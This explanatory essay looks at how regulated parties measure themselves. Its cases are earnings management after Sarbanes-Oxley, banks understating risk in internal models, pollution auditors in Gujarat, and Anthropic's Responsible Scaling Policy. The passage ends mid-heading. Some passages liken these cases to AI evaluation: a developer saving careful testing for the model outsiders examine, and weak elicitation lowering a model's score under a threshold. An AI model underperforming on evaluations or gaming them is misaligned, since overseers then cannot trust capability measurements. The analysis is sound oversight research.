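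In *Earnings management in the short- and long-term post-regulation periods*, Espahbodi, Espahbodi and colleagues (2021) used data from 1996 to 2018 and found that accrual management fell at first and then returned to its old level, while real earnings management fell and stayed lower. The rebound in accruals has some independent support in work they cite by Kedia and co-authors, who found that companies stopped copying each other's bad accounting in 2003 to 2005 and resumed it in 2006 to 2008, perhaps because they had become less afraid.

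Their result on real earnings management depends on five added controls, including size, growth, past profit and future sales. The usual models predict a company's spending from its sales and its industry. An old manufacturer that needs little research therefore looks as if it has cut research to raise its reported profit, and the controls are meant to remove this error. When Espahbodi and colleagues dropped the controls, real earnings management rose after the law, as in the earlier study. They concede that the controls may also remove actual manipulation, for instance at a company that manages its profit every year. It is fair to say that accrual management fell for a few years, but that nobody has reliably measured how real earnings management changed.

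### Fewer one-cent beats

Koh and colleagues compared how companies' earnings measured up to analysts' forecasts in two periods, 1987 to mid-2001 and 2003 to mid-2006, leaving out the turmoil in between. In the later period, the share of companies that matched the forecast or beat it by no more than a cent was 10.4 percentage points lower than the earlier trend and economic growth would predict. (Such results made up 17.8% of the whole sample.) The share that beat the forecast by more than a cent fell about 4 points below its trend, but that drop disappeared without the assumption that the earlier upward trend would have continued.

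| | 1987 to mid-2001 | 2003 to mid-2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra share return for matching the forecast or beating it by up to a cent | 2.5% | 0.2% |
| Extra share return for beating it by more than a cent | 7.2% | 3.8% |
| Successful quarters that needed profit-raising abnormal accruals | 47.3% | 42.8% |
| Successful quarters that needed a lowered forecast | 8.0% | 10.9% |
| Successful quarters that needed neither | 48% | 52% |

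The first two rows control for the profit news, and "successful" means that the company met or beat the analysts' last forecast. The 47.3% figure is not evidence that nearly half of these companies managed their profit, because even an accrual measure consisting of pure noise would make many narrow successes look managed. The noise was probably similar in both periods, though, so the decline is more informative than the level.

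The measure of lowered forecasts has a different weakness, because a real downturn that analysts saw coming would look the same as guidance. Koh and colleagues predicted each company's profit from its past results and treated a much lower analyst forecast as a sign of guidance. The result still held when they added share returns, which should capture some of the bad news, to the prediction.

On these figures, total management fell slightly, because accrual management fell more than the use of lowered forecasts rose. But the comparison leaves out management of real activity, which the researchers considered too hard to measure. They discuss a 2006 working paper by Bartov and Cohen, which found that accrual and forecast management had both declined and that management of real activity was unchanged.

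Koh and colleagues do not try to separate the effects of the law from those of the scandals, because Congress acted too quickly for the data to distinguish them. They also note that the stock market bubble had burst shortly before. Their own table suggests that investors may have stopped paying extra for the last cent of earnings, which would have given managers less reason to chase it, whatever the law required.

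### Inspecting the auditors

Evidence on audit inspections is better because some foreign governments barred the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) from inspecting audit firms on their territory, even though those firms audited companies listed in the US. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared these firms with auditors that the board could inspect. The scandals and the rest of the law affected the clients of both groups, so differences between the groups are more likely to come from inspection. The inspectable auditors reported more weaknesses in internal controls and more doubts about clients' survival, and their clients showed less earnings management. The two groups had not differed before inspections began.

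Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, separated the effect of inspections from that of the rest of the law. They studied companies in 55 countries that had no US listing but whose auditors the PCAOB inspected because of other clients. Audit quality improved after an auditor's first inspection, and by more than it had under the threat of inspection alone. The companies' executives had signed nothing under the US law, so the improvement must have come through the auditor.

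Inspection reports also affect audits inside the US. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (DeFond and Lennox, 2015) reports that audit firms issued more adverse opinions after inspectors found more faults in their audits of internal controls. The extra opinions went to clients that deserved them, and audit fees rose. The published version compares changes across audit firms and years, so a shock that hit all firms together, such as the scandals, cannot explain the pattern.

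None of these studies tracks total earnings management, and inspection might even make cutting research more attractive. *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2015) used the fact that inspections reached companies at different times, and found that share prices reacted more strongly to surprises in profit afterwards, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more. Ewert and Wagenhofer's 2005 model predicts more real earnings management, such as cutting research, when share prices react more strongly to reported profit.

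Auditors can also manage their inspection results. Large audit firms run their own internal inspections, and Aobdia and Petacchi, in *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort*, found that audit teams can often predict which of their audits will be inspected. The teams put extra effort into those audits, which makes a good rating more likely. After a good rating, they return to their earlier level of effort. After a bad one, they do more work on that client in later years. This improves the client's accounts, but only where the PCAOB has not judged the firm's inspection programme deficient. An AI developer that knows which model outsiders will examine could likewise save its careful testing for that one.

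The threat of losing clients seems to add little pressure on audit firms. Clive Lennox and Jeffrey Pittman studied 483 inspection reports and found that firms with bad reports did not lose market share, according to CFO, a magazine for finance executives. Any pressure has to come from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, whose staff reported in March 2025 that 39% of the audits they inspected in 2024 lacked enough evidence to support the auditor's opinion, down from 46% a year earlier. Inspectors pick riskier audits on purpose, so these rates do not describe audits in general. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the board and moved its work to the SEC, but the provision was dropped in the Senate.

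### Recovering executives' pay

Sarbanes-Oxley also introduced a clawback, a power to recover pay. If misconduct forces a company to correct its accounts, the chief executive and finance chief must return bonuses and share-sale profits from the year after the false report. Cohen and colleagues found that the link between executives' unvested options and profit-raising accruals weakened after the law, and they suggest the clawback as one possible reason. The same executives then engaged in more real earnings management, such as cutting research to raise profits, which does not trigger the clawback because the accounts need no correction.

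Many companies later adopted clawbacks voluntarily. Chan and co-authors studied these companies in *The Accounting Review* in 2015 and found that after adoption accrual management fell and real earnings management rose, with no clear fall in the total. Most of the companies adopted clawbacks several years after the scandals, so the panic of 2002 probably did not cause the shift. But because adoption was voluntary, their boards may have been making other changes at the same time. In 2022 the SEC required listed companies to have clawbacks that apply regardless of fault. These still apply only when a company corrects its accounts, so they do not cover real earnings management.

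### Reconciling adjusted profit

Before Sarbanes-Oxley, a company could announce an "adjusted" profit with little explanation of what it had left out. Since 2003, an SEC rule that the law required has made companies publish the closest official figure next to the adjusted one and list the differences. If a company announces an adjusted profit of $1.02 a share and an official one of $0.90, it has to explain the $0.12 difference, for example by showing that it left out restructuring costs.

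Kolev, Marquardt and McVay found in 2008 that the costs companies left out of adjusted earnings became less likely to recur after the rule, which is what investors would want. But "special items", the category for one-off costs, became more likely to recur, which suggests that some managers had begun to file ordinary running costs there. The exclusions improved taken together, so the rule probably did reduce management of the figures overall. It is hard to credit the rule alone, though, because it took effect just after the scandals and alongside the rest of the law.

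### Reporting less often

Another proposal would leave auditing unchanged but reduce how often companies have to meet a financial target. In September 2025, President Trump called for US companies to report every six months instead of every three.

There is some evidence in favour of less frequent reporting. *The real business effects of quarterly reporting* found that, in years when companies narrowly reached a profit benchmark, those reporting quarterly showed more real earnings management than those reporting half-yearly. The British experience is less encouraging. The UK began to require quarterly reports in 2007 and dropped the requirement in 2014. Nallareddy, Pozen and Rajgopal found no significant effect on companies' investment when the rule came in. By the end of 2015, fewer than one company in ten had stopped reporting quarterly, so most managers still had a number to meet every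 three months.

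## Banks that measure their own risk

For almost twenty years, large banks have worked under much the same arrangement as AI developers with capability thresholds. They measure the risk of their own loans and must hold more capital when the measured risk is higher. Capital is money from shareholders, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Banks consider it an expensive way to fund loans, so they would rather report low risk.

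The rules come from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors whose standards national authorities write into law. Its first agreement, in 1988, sorted loans into a few broad categories. A loan to a struggling company needed as much capital as a loan to a solid one, so a bank could earn more interest on the same capital by lending to the struggling one. The second agreement, Basel II, addressed this by letting large banks estimate the risk of each loan with their own models. Germany introduced it in 2007.

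### From a default estimate to a capital charge

Under the model-based approach, a bank estimates the probability that a borrower will default within a year. A formula in the rules turns that probability into a risk weight, and the bank must hold capital equal to 8% of the loan multiplied by that weight. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) gives figures for a typical German company loan without collateral. A default probability of 0.38% produces a risk weight of 65%, so a loan of €100 million requires about €5.2 million of capital. At 0.49%, the weight is 73% and the same loan requires about €5.8 million.

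The lower estimate saves more than €600,000 and would be very hard to prove wrong. Among 1,000 such companies, it implies about four defaults a year instead of five. Chance alone can easily change a year's total by two, so a supervisor might need more than ten years of records to tell which estimate was right.

Under the formula, a bank also saves far more capital by taking a tenth of a percentage point off a very safe borrower's estimated probability of default than by taking the same amount off a risky borrower's.

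### What German banks reported

Of the 1,603 German banks that Behn and colleagues studied, 45 adopted internal models. These banks moved their loans to the new approach one portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved each model. During the transition, a bank's capital requirements depended on its own estimates for some loans and on fixed standard weights for others, and it reported default probabilities for both. The table shows the averages for 2008 to 2012.

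| | Loans under internal models | Loans still under standard weights |
|---|---|---|
| Default probability the bank reported | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Loans that actually defaulted within a year | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Risk weight (for standard loans, what the model formula would give) | 49% | 59% |
| Interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

Banks underestimated defaults on loans where the estimate determined their capital requirements, and slightly overestimated them on loans where it did not. The two groups might contain different kinds of borrower, so Behn and colleagues also looked at companies that had borrowed from two of these banks, with one loan under each approach. Both banks were estimating the chance that the same company would default that year, but the estimates that determined capital requirements were 22% to 29% lower.

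The gap between reported default probabilities and actual default rates was widest for the loans where a small change in the reported probability changes required capital the most. In the quarter of loans that banks rated safest, the average reported probability was 0.06% and the actual default rate was 0.53%. At the reported probabilities, banks needed €1.9 million of capital for every €100 million lent without collateral. At the actual default rate, they would have needed €6.1 million. Across all the model-based loans in the sample, using actual default rates would have raised required capital by €34.7 billion, or 76%. Weakly capitalised banks also reported lower default probabilities than better-capitalised banks did for the same company in the same year.

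The underestimation was concentrated in new loans. Banks did not cut their estimates on existing loans when a portfolio switched to the new approach, a change supervisors would probably have noticed. By 2010, banks had underestimated defaults on loans from the first year of the new regime by about one percentage point more than on loans from the year before. An estimate can include a loan officer's opinion of, say, the quality of a company's management, so it can change without any alteration to the approved model. Behn and colleagues suggest that banks had less reason to record unfavourable opinions once these raised their capital requirements.

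It is harder to establish whether banks knew their risk estimates were too low. They charged higher interest on the loans they reported as safer, which Behn and colleagues read as a sign that they did. But the researchers had to infer the rates from repayment records, and could do so for only about 11,800 of nearly 300,000 observations. They also consider an innocent explanation. A bank whose model is too optimistic about a company will tend to offer it the best terms and win its business, so new loans would carry low estimates without anybody deliberately lowering them. This fits the concentration of low estimates in new loans, but it fits the interest rates badly, because an over-optimistic bank should have charged less. Behn and colleagues do not allege fraud, and they cannot rule out that some of the bias was unconscious.

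### Different banks, same borrower

When banks lend jointly, American supervisors collect several banks' risk estimates for the same loan. *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) compares each estimate with the median for that loan, using records for fifteen very large banks from 2010 to 2013. One bank's estimates averaged 25% below the median and another's averaged 69% above it.

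Banks that were short of capital tended to report lower risk estimates. For each percentage point less in a bank's capital ratio (its core capital divided by its risk-weighted assets), its estimates were 0.07 percentage points lower relative to the median, or about a tenth of the estimate for a typical loan. Across whole portfolios, the estimates of banks with low and high capital could differ by as much as one percentage point, enough to change the risk-weighted value of a typical loan by a third.

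Reverse causation cannot easily explain why banks with less capital gave lower risk estimates, because lower estimates raise a bank's capital ratio, so banks that understate risk should look better capitalised. The link also held within each bank over time, and it was stronger for privately owned borrowers, about which outsiders know little. Differences in risk tolerance, with some banks holding less capital and worrying less about defaults, would not easily explain these patterns. The estimates of low-capital banks also explained less of the interest those banks charged, which suggests that they priced loans on information missing from the estimates.

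Plosser and Santos measured how much banks' estimates differed, not how accurate they were, so their data cannot show whether the low estimates were too low or the high ones too cautious. Some banks were still in a trial period, when their estimates did not yet determine their capital requirements.

### Trading losses and back-testing

Banks report their trading risk separately, and a supervisor can check this figure against actual losses. The usual measure is value-at-risk, a loss that the bank expects to exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. Back-testing means counting the days when losses did exceed it, which supervisors call exceptions. A bank that takes more risk should report a higher value-at-risk, so honest banks should have about the same number of exceptions however much risk they take.

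Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, collected these exception counts for 16 large banks in the US, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2013. The average was 0.54 a quarter, close to the 0.63 expected from an accurate measure, but it was 0.09 before the financial crisis and 1.52 from 2007 to 2009. When a bank's equity fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the following quarter. This figure compares each bank with its own average and removes shocks that hit all banks in the same quarter. Begley and colleagues estimate that a bank whose equity fell this much was understating its trading risk by about 20%. Sizova, with a larger hand-collected data set, also reports evidence of under-reporting.

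The rules penalise banks with too many exceptions. A bank's capital charge for trading is its value-at-risk over ten days multiplied by three. If the bank has five or more exceptions in a year, the multiplier starts to rise, and the bank has to convince its supervisor that its model is sound. At ten exceptions the multiplier reaches four, and in extreme cases the supervisor can withdraw permission to use the model.

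A simplified example shows how weak the financial part of this penalty is. Suppose a bank's true value-at-risk is $100 million, so it should hold $300 million, but it reports $75 million and holds $225 million. If its daily results follow a bell curve, losses will exceed the understated figure on about 4% of days, or ten times a year. The multiplier then rises from three to four, and the requirement becomes 4 × $75 million, or $300 million. The bank now has to hold the correct amount, but only after a year with $75 million too little capital. A bank in trouble may value that year highly. Any real deterrent has to come from the supervisor's scrutiny and the threat of losing permission to use its own model.

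Begley and colleagues also found that banks already heading for a penalty went on to have more exceptions. Banks with four to eight exceptions over the previous three quarters averaged 2.38 in the next one, compared with 0.28 for banks with fewer. Begley and colleagues argue that a bank that expects the extra scrutiny anyway has less to lose by under-reporting. This is weaker evidence than the link with equity, because the higher group has 24 observations, and a bank that under-reported only because its model was bad would also have exceptions quarter after quarter.

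Back-testing at least gives a supervisor a result for every trading day, which nobody has for a capability threshold.

### What internal models do well

Banks know things about their borrowers that a fixed table of weights leaves out. In the German data, approved models distinguished companies that later defaulted from those that did not more accurately than models still awaiting approval. A model can rank borrowers well and still understate the risk of all of them, so scrapping such a model would lose useful information along with the bias. Behn and colleagues also found that banks using internal models increased their lending by about 9% relative to other banks. They leave open whether the reform did more harm than good overall.

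Differences between banks are not proof of manipulation either. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent*, found that the default probabilities estimated by nine large US banks varied widely, but only a few banks were consistently above or below the median. Estimates of how much a bank would lose after a default did differ consistently, by enough to affect capital. Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, in *Banking on Disagreement*, trace some of the disagreement over the same borrower to different credit models and private information, but also to banks' incentives. Honest disagreement can account for most of the variation, but it does not explain why the low estimates came disproportionately from banks that were short of capital.

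### Approval and the output floor

Supervisors had approved all the German models. A bank first had to show that it had used the model internally for at least three years, and then validate it annually. But supervisors checked hundreds of models one at a time, each with few defaults to learn from, and they could not see the interest rates that suggested something was wrong. In 2017 the European Central Bank, which now supervises many of these banks, began a review of internal models that involved more than 200 on-site examinations.

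The Basel Committee responded, also in 2017, by limiting what a bank can gain from a low estimate. Under its output floor, a bank's total risk-weighted assets cannot be less than 72.5% of what the standard weights would give. A bank that held only unsecured company loans with a standard weight of 100% would need at least €5.8 million of capital for every €100 million lent, whatever its models estimated. That happens to be close to the €6.1 million that actual defaults implied for the German loans with the lowest reported risk.

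A bank whose models put its capital requirement below the floor gains nothing by lowering its risk estimates further, but a bank above the floor still has an incentive to lower them. The floor also brings back some of the old problem, since a bank held at the floor needs no more capital for a risky loan than for a safe one in the same category. A comparable rule for AI might require a minimum level of security for every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, whatever the developer's tests showed. Developers would sometimes have to provide that security for harmless models.

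The EU's revised Capital Requirements Regulation set the floor at 50% in 2025 and 55% in 2026, and raises it in steps to 72.5% in 2030. Until the end of 2032, it lets banks use a standard weight of 65% for companies without a credit rating if the bank's own model puts the default probability at 0.5% or less. This concession lowers the minimum in the example from €5.8 million to about €3.8 million, so a bank's own estimate still affects how strict the floor is. In January 2025, the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority postponed the start of its version to January 2027. Researchers will need several years of data on defaults to learn whether the floor has made banks' estimates more accurate.

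The US plans to go further on loans. The largest American banks now calculate their capital requirement twice, once with internal models and once with standard weights, and must meet the higher figure. In March 2026, regulators proposed replacing this with a single standardised calculation for banks with at least $700 billion in assets, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). An earlier attempt in 2023 met "significant backlash", according to another law firm, Debevoise (2026). Bautzer and Wilkes (2026) pointed out in May, in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*, that the new proposal set no deadline for banks to comply. It was still not final on 1 December, when Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, told Congress to expect a vote by the end of the year, according to Schroeder (2026) in *Fed set to finalize ‘Basel’ bank capital rules by end of year*.

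According to Mondaq's *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework*, the proposal makes an exception for trading, keeping internal models for market risk and rejecting the output floor there. American supervisors would still rely on approval and back-testing to check the banks' estimates of trading losses. Those safeguards were already in place when the banks that Begley and colleagues studied under-reported their risk.

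## Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Banks estimate their own risk, but measurements by outsiders can be unreliable too. In 1996 Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, gave outside auditors the job of measuring plants' pollution, and their readings turned out to have badly understated it. In 2009 four economists and the state regulator changed how about half of the audited plants in two cities got their auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports the results, which are some of the best experimental evidence on how to design an audit.

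### Audits that cost less than the tests

Under a High Court order, plants with high pollution potential had to send a yearly audit to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Each plant chose and paid a certified audit firm. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, took samples of waste water and chimney gas, and reported the readings to the plant and the board.

As safeguards, the scheme barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row and let the board strike off auditors who filed false reports. Three former SEC chairmen argued for compulsory rotation of this kind in the debate over Sarbanes-Oxley, though the final law left it out. In Gujarat, rotation was not enough to keep audits honest, probably because a firm that had to give up one plant could use its reputation for leniency to win another.

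Plants reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit. Most were textile plants, where a proper audit cost roughly 40,000 rupees. Duflo and colleagues conclude that auditors often skipped some of the measurements. An auditor who has already agreed on the result with the client has no reason to pay for laboratory tests.

The board thought the reports useless and barely reviewed them. Manufacturers went to court to end the scheme, complaining that the board never did anything with the audits. According to a teaching case from the Harvard Kennedy School (2016), the High Court ruled against the manufacturers in 2010 and told the board to ensure that the data "does not collect dust in the archives of the office".

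### Four changes at once

The experiment covered 473 plants in Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, during the 2009 and 2010 audits. The researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to a new audit system and left 240 under the old one.

Under the new system, a random draw decided which auditor each plant had to use. The auditor received 45,000 rupees from a central pool that the researchers had raised, whatever the readings were. This covered the average cost of real sampling and left a small profit.

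Staff from engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same point in the plant, typically about ten days later. These independent repeat measurements are called back-checks. Auditors knew the odds of a back-check but not which readings the colleges would repeat.

In the second year, auditors' pay began to depend on their accuracy. For each pollutant, the researchers took the gap between the auditor's reading and the back-check and divided it by the normal spread of back-check readings, so that they could average across pollutants. If an auditor reports 140 units of dust, the back-check finds 230, and the spread is 100, the auditor's score for dust is −0.9. Pollution varies from day to day in both directions, so honest differences tend to cancel out in the average, but consistent under-reporting does not. The most accurate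 half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees an audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants under the old system. The researchers did not warn the auditors or pass these results to the board. About six months after the last audits, they measured pollution again at 408 of the plants.

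### More honest readings

The legal limit for particulates, the dust and soot in chimney gas, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants were below this limit, but the back-checks found that 59% were above it. The first two rows of the table cover particulates, and the last two combine eight air and water pollutants.

| | Old system | New system |
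|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, back-checks | 19% | 14% |
| All readings within the limit, auditors | about 85% | about 67% |
| All readings within the limit, back-checks | about 56% | about 62% |

The auditors' readings clustered just under the limit, but the back-checks did not. Both would have clustered there if plants had cleaned up just enough to comply, or if the regulator had set the limit at a level most plants already met. The back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. Nobody gains by making a clean plant look dirtier, so auditors were probably writing down plausible numbers without measuring.

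Under the old system, auditors falsely reported compliance in about 29 of every 100 readings. The new system cut that number by 23, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued, since auditors still placed 39% of particulate readings just under the limit, while back-checks found only 14% there.

The average reading also became more accurate. Auditors under the old system reported pollution 0.30 standard deviations below the back-checks, and the new system removed about 70% of that gap. For biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of organic waste in water, a gap of 0.30 standard deviations is about 60 milligrams a litre at plants whose waste water got no further treatment, or twice the limit of 30.

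In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. These firms reported higher pollution at the plants where they were randomly assigned and paid a fixed fee than at their other plants, so the results are not due to better auditors signing up for the new system. A direct comparison of these firms' readings with back-checks gave an estimate that was similar in size but too imprecise to rule out chance.

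### Cleaner plants, but only the dirtiest

Pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations at the plants under the new system, compared with the others. Nearly all of the fall was in waste water, and the estimated change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. J-PAL, a research centre that took part, combines air and water pollutants in its case study, *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, and reports a 28% fall, which hides the difference. Some of the estimated fall also comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. Capping the most extreme readings shrinks the fall to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although Duflo and colleagues argue that those readings were genuine.

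The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the board's records suggest this was because they faced the harshest penalties. When an inspection found a plant less than 50% over a limit, the board threatened closure or cut off its power in under 10% of cases. Above ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70%. A plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest auditor, so it had little reason to spend money on cleaning up.

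Duflo and colleagues estimate the cost of the reform at $1,300 a plant and the benefit of the lower pollution at $7,300, but they call these numbers far from definitive.

### What the experiment cannot separate

Because the plants were assigned at random, the new system almost certainly caused the more honest reporting. But the researchers introduced the changes as a package, and the sample was too small to test each one separately. They argue that the changes depend on each other. Without back-checks, an auditor could accept a higher fee and still invent the readings. Back-checks alone would be weak if plants could still choose their auditors, because lenient auditors would keep winning clients.

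There is some separate evidence that paying auditors for accuracy had an effect. Reported pollution at the plants under the new system fell gradually during the first year, then rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began at the start of 2010. Duflo and colleagues attribute the decline to plants cutting their pollution. Auditors may also have become less careful as they learned that inaccurate readings carried no penalty. Under either explanation, the rise suggests that the bonus mattered, provided that nothing else changed for these plants at the same time.

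Under the new system, auditors still scheduled their visits in advance, so a plant could run its filters only on that day. About 30% of plants filed no audit under either system. The results cover only two years, and the back-checkers might have begun to collude with the auditors over a longer period.

Two conditions made the experiment easier than many audits. First, a second team could go to the same pipe with the same equipment and check within weeks whether a reading was about right. A supervisor may need a decade of defaults to check a bank's loan estimates, and two competent teams testing an AI model can get different scores because one tried harder to draw out its abilities. Second, the regulator could cut off a plant's electricity and had done so to about 10% of these plants in the year before the experiment. Without that threat, honest readings would probably have had much less effect.

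### After the reform

The board adopted much of the new system across the state in 2015. A summary by 3ie, a non-profit that funded the study, lists random assignment, a preset fee and rechecks by academic auditors as parts of the new scheme, but not pay for accuracy. Software now assigns the auditors without input from plants or officials, and plants pay a fixed cost. The board was still allotting auditors at random for 2020-21, according to Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders* (2020).

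India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), examined 26 pollution audits from 2017-18 and 2018-19 at Gujarat sites including power stations, refineries and textile plants. *Other important issues*, a chapter of CAG's 2022 report on the state's air pollution, reported that chimney readings in the audits did not match the state pollution board's own inspections or the plants' continuous sensors. This does not prove that auditors had gone back to underreporting their clients' pollution, because emissions can vary from day to day and the chapter does not say whether the audit readings were higher or lower. But the board had not asked the auditors about missing data, and the public could not read the reports. Only six of the 26 audits calculated a plant's total emissions, and five of those got it wrong. The state replied that its limits apply to concentrations, not totals.

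The state also left the board with fewer people to read the audits when it cut the board's staff posts from 728 to 505 in February 2018. Between 2007-08 and 2019-20, the number of permits the board oversaw under three main sets of pollution rules more than tripled, while the number of samples it collected rose by a quarter.

Some of the same economists have since worked with the board on a system that relies less on auditors. Sensors in chimneys in Surat send continuous readings, and a randomly chosen group of plants joined a market where they trade permits for the particulates they emit. J-PAL reports that these plants emitted 20% to 30% less than plants under ordinary limits. Every unit of pollution costs money in the market, so a plant has no particular advantage in landing just under a limit, though it would still gain from a sensor that reads low.

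### Auditors by lottery in Italy

Italy changed only who chooses the auditor, and researchers disagree about the result. Town councils used to pick the professionals who audit their accounts, and reappointed 57% of them. A 2011 law required each council to switch to a random draw when its auditor's three-year term ended. The terms ended at different times, so economists can compare towns that switched early with towns that switched later.

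Barone, Conti and colleagues (2020), in *Auditors' Conflict of Interest*, found that towns reported smaller surpluses and more signs of financial distress once their auditors were chosen by random draw. They interpret this as greater honesty, because independent auditors exposed problems that friendly ones had hidden. To test this, they looked at the first digits of the figures in each town's accounts. In many kinds of genuine data, about 30% of figures begin with a 1 and fewer than 5% with a 9, and invented figures often don't follow this pattern. The random draw brought the digits closer to the pattern in central and southern Italy, but not across the country as a whole.

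Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, studied the same law and found the opposite. Surpluses rose by 8% and debt repayments by 9%, mostly because towns collected more property tax from previously untaxed buildings. The comparison groups may explain part of the disagreement. Barone and colleagues used towns in some self-governing regions as a control group, while Vannutelli excluded those regions because they set their own fiscal rules.

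Both papers present their result as a success for independent auditors. They may be right, because an independent auditor might expose a hidden deficit, which lowers the reported surplus, or push a mayor to collect taxes, which raises it. A change in the reported surplus in either direction therefore cannot show whether the audits became more accurate. Italy had nothing comparable to the back-checks that tested the audits' accuracy in Gujarat.

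Random selection may also produce less knowledgeable auditors. Vannutelli found larger effects where auditors had more expertise, which suggests a trade-off between independence and expertise. In small towns, however, newcomers to the auditing pool produced most of the improvement. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where learning a client's books takes time. Large Italian towns never accepted the loss of control, and in December 2019 won back the right to choose the head of their audit committee.

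### Five features of an audit

The table uses five questions that apply to any audit to compare Gujarat's audits with those under the national Environment Audit Rules. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued the rules in August 2025. In June 2026 the environment minister presented the national audits as a tool against illegal mining, according to *Third-Party Audits Mandated to Curb Illegal Mining* (2026).

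| | Gujarat's old system | The experiment | India's 2025 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | The plant | A random draw | A random draw, though another clause mentions audits that the project's owner assigns |
| Who pays? | The plant, at a negotiated price | A central pool, at a fixed rate | Left to later guidelines |
| Who re-measures? | Nobody routinely | Engineering colleges, for 20% of readings | Government inspectors, whose reports override the auditor's |
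| What does accuracy earn? | Little, and it could lose clients | Up to 17,500 rupees more per audit | Falsifying data can end an auditor's registration |
| What does a bad reading trigger? | Rarely anything | Penalties, mostly for readings far over the limit | Compensation, if the authorities require it |

Plants can bear the cost of an audit without paying the auditor directly. Under an order of the Odisha State Pollution Control Board (2017), in eastern India, plants pay a set fee to the board, which picks the auditor at random and pays them. But Odisha exempts medium-risk plants from routine inspection if they submit such an audit, which removes one source of measurements to compare with the auditor's. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for auditing AI developers, also warns against letting companies choose their own auditors.

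*The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, published by Law and Other Things, argues that unclear authority and poor transparency under the national rules could undermine the auditors' credibility. The fee guidelines will matter at least as much. If a plant can negotiate the fee, a randomly assigned auditor may again have to work for less than the cost of the samples.

The penalties for a bad reading have to be heavy enough that a plant would rather clean up. But heavier penalties also increase the bribe a plant would be willing to pay for a false reading. An audit that can close a factory therefore needs more back-checks than one with no consequences.

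## Anthropic's capability thresholds and safety goals

From September 2023 to February 2026, Anthropic, the AI developer that makes the Claude models, worked under a rule whose penalty could have halted its main business. Unlike the plants in Gujarat, the company wrote the rule itself. It also ran the tests that would trigger the penalty and interpreted the results. It then withdrew the penalty, and the person who led the change said one reason was that the penalty had put pressure on those judgements.

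### If a model can, then Anthropic must

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the first safety framework from any AI developer. Anthropic (2026) describes the original design as if-then commitments, in which passing a capability threshold triggered a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-3, for instance, applied to models that could help people make biological weapons, and added protection against misuse and theft of the model's weights. Anthropic left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined, hoping to fill them in once it knew more about the models that would need them.

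Anthropic would pause development and deployment if the safeguards were not ready in time. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research group GovAI, points out that the policy also had an escape clause. At first the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection.

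The 2023 version also required testers to devote 1% of compute to elicitation, test at least every three months and leave a buffer for a sixfold increase in scale. Version 2.0 replaced most of these requirements with general duties in October 2024, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Testers now had to match the effort of realistic attackers and estimate informally what further scaling would do. The maximum interval between rounds of testing rose to six months. Staff had to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold, rather than run tests agreed in advance.

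Anthropic had reasons for all of this. Fixed methods went out of date, quarterly deadlines rushed the testers, and nobody knew how to predict a sixfold buffer with any confidence. The changes also left more to the company's judgement, and they arrived together with a list of occasions on which it had broken its own rules. Anthropic admitted four shortfalls in the first year:

- It finished one round of tests three days late.
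- It replaced the tasks that the policy named for testing autonomy, without changing the policy.
- Some tests lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers.
- Tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer.

Anthropic judged that none of the four cases had created more than minimal risk, which is plausible for the models of 2024. But it responded to three of them by changing the rule. Only the weak elicitation led to a change in practice. That case was the most serious, because weak elicitation lowers the score of a model that has to stay under a limit.

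### A security standard narrowed just before it applied

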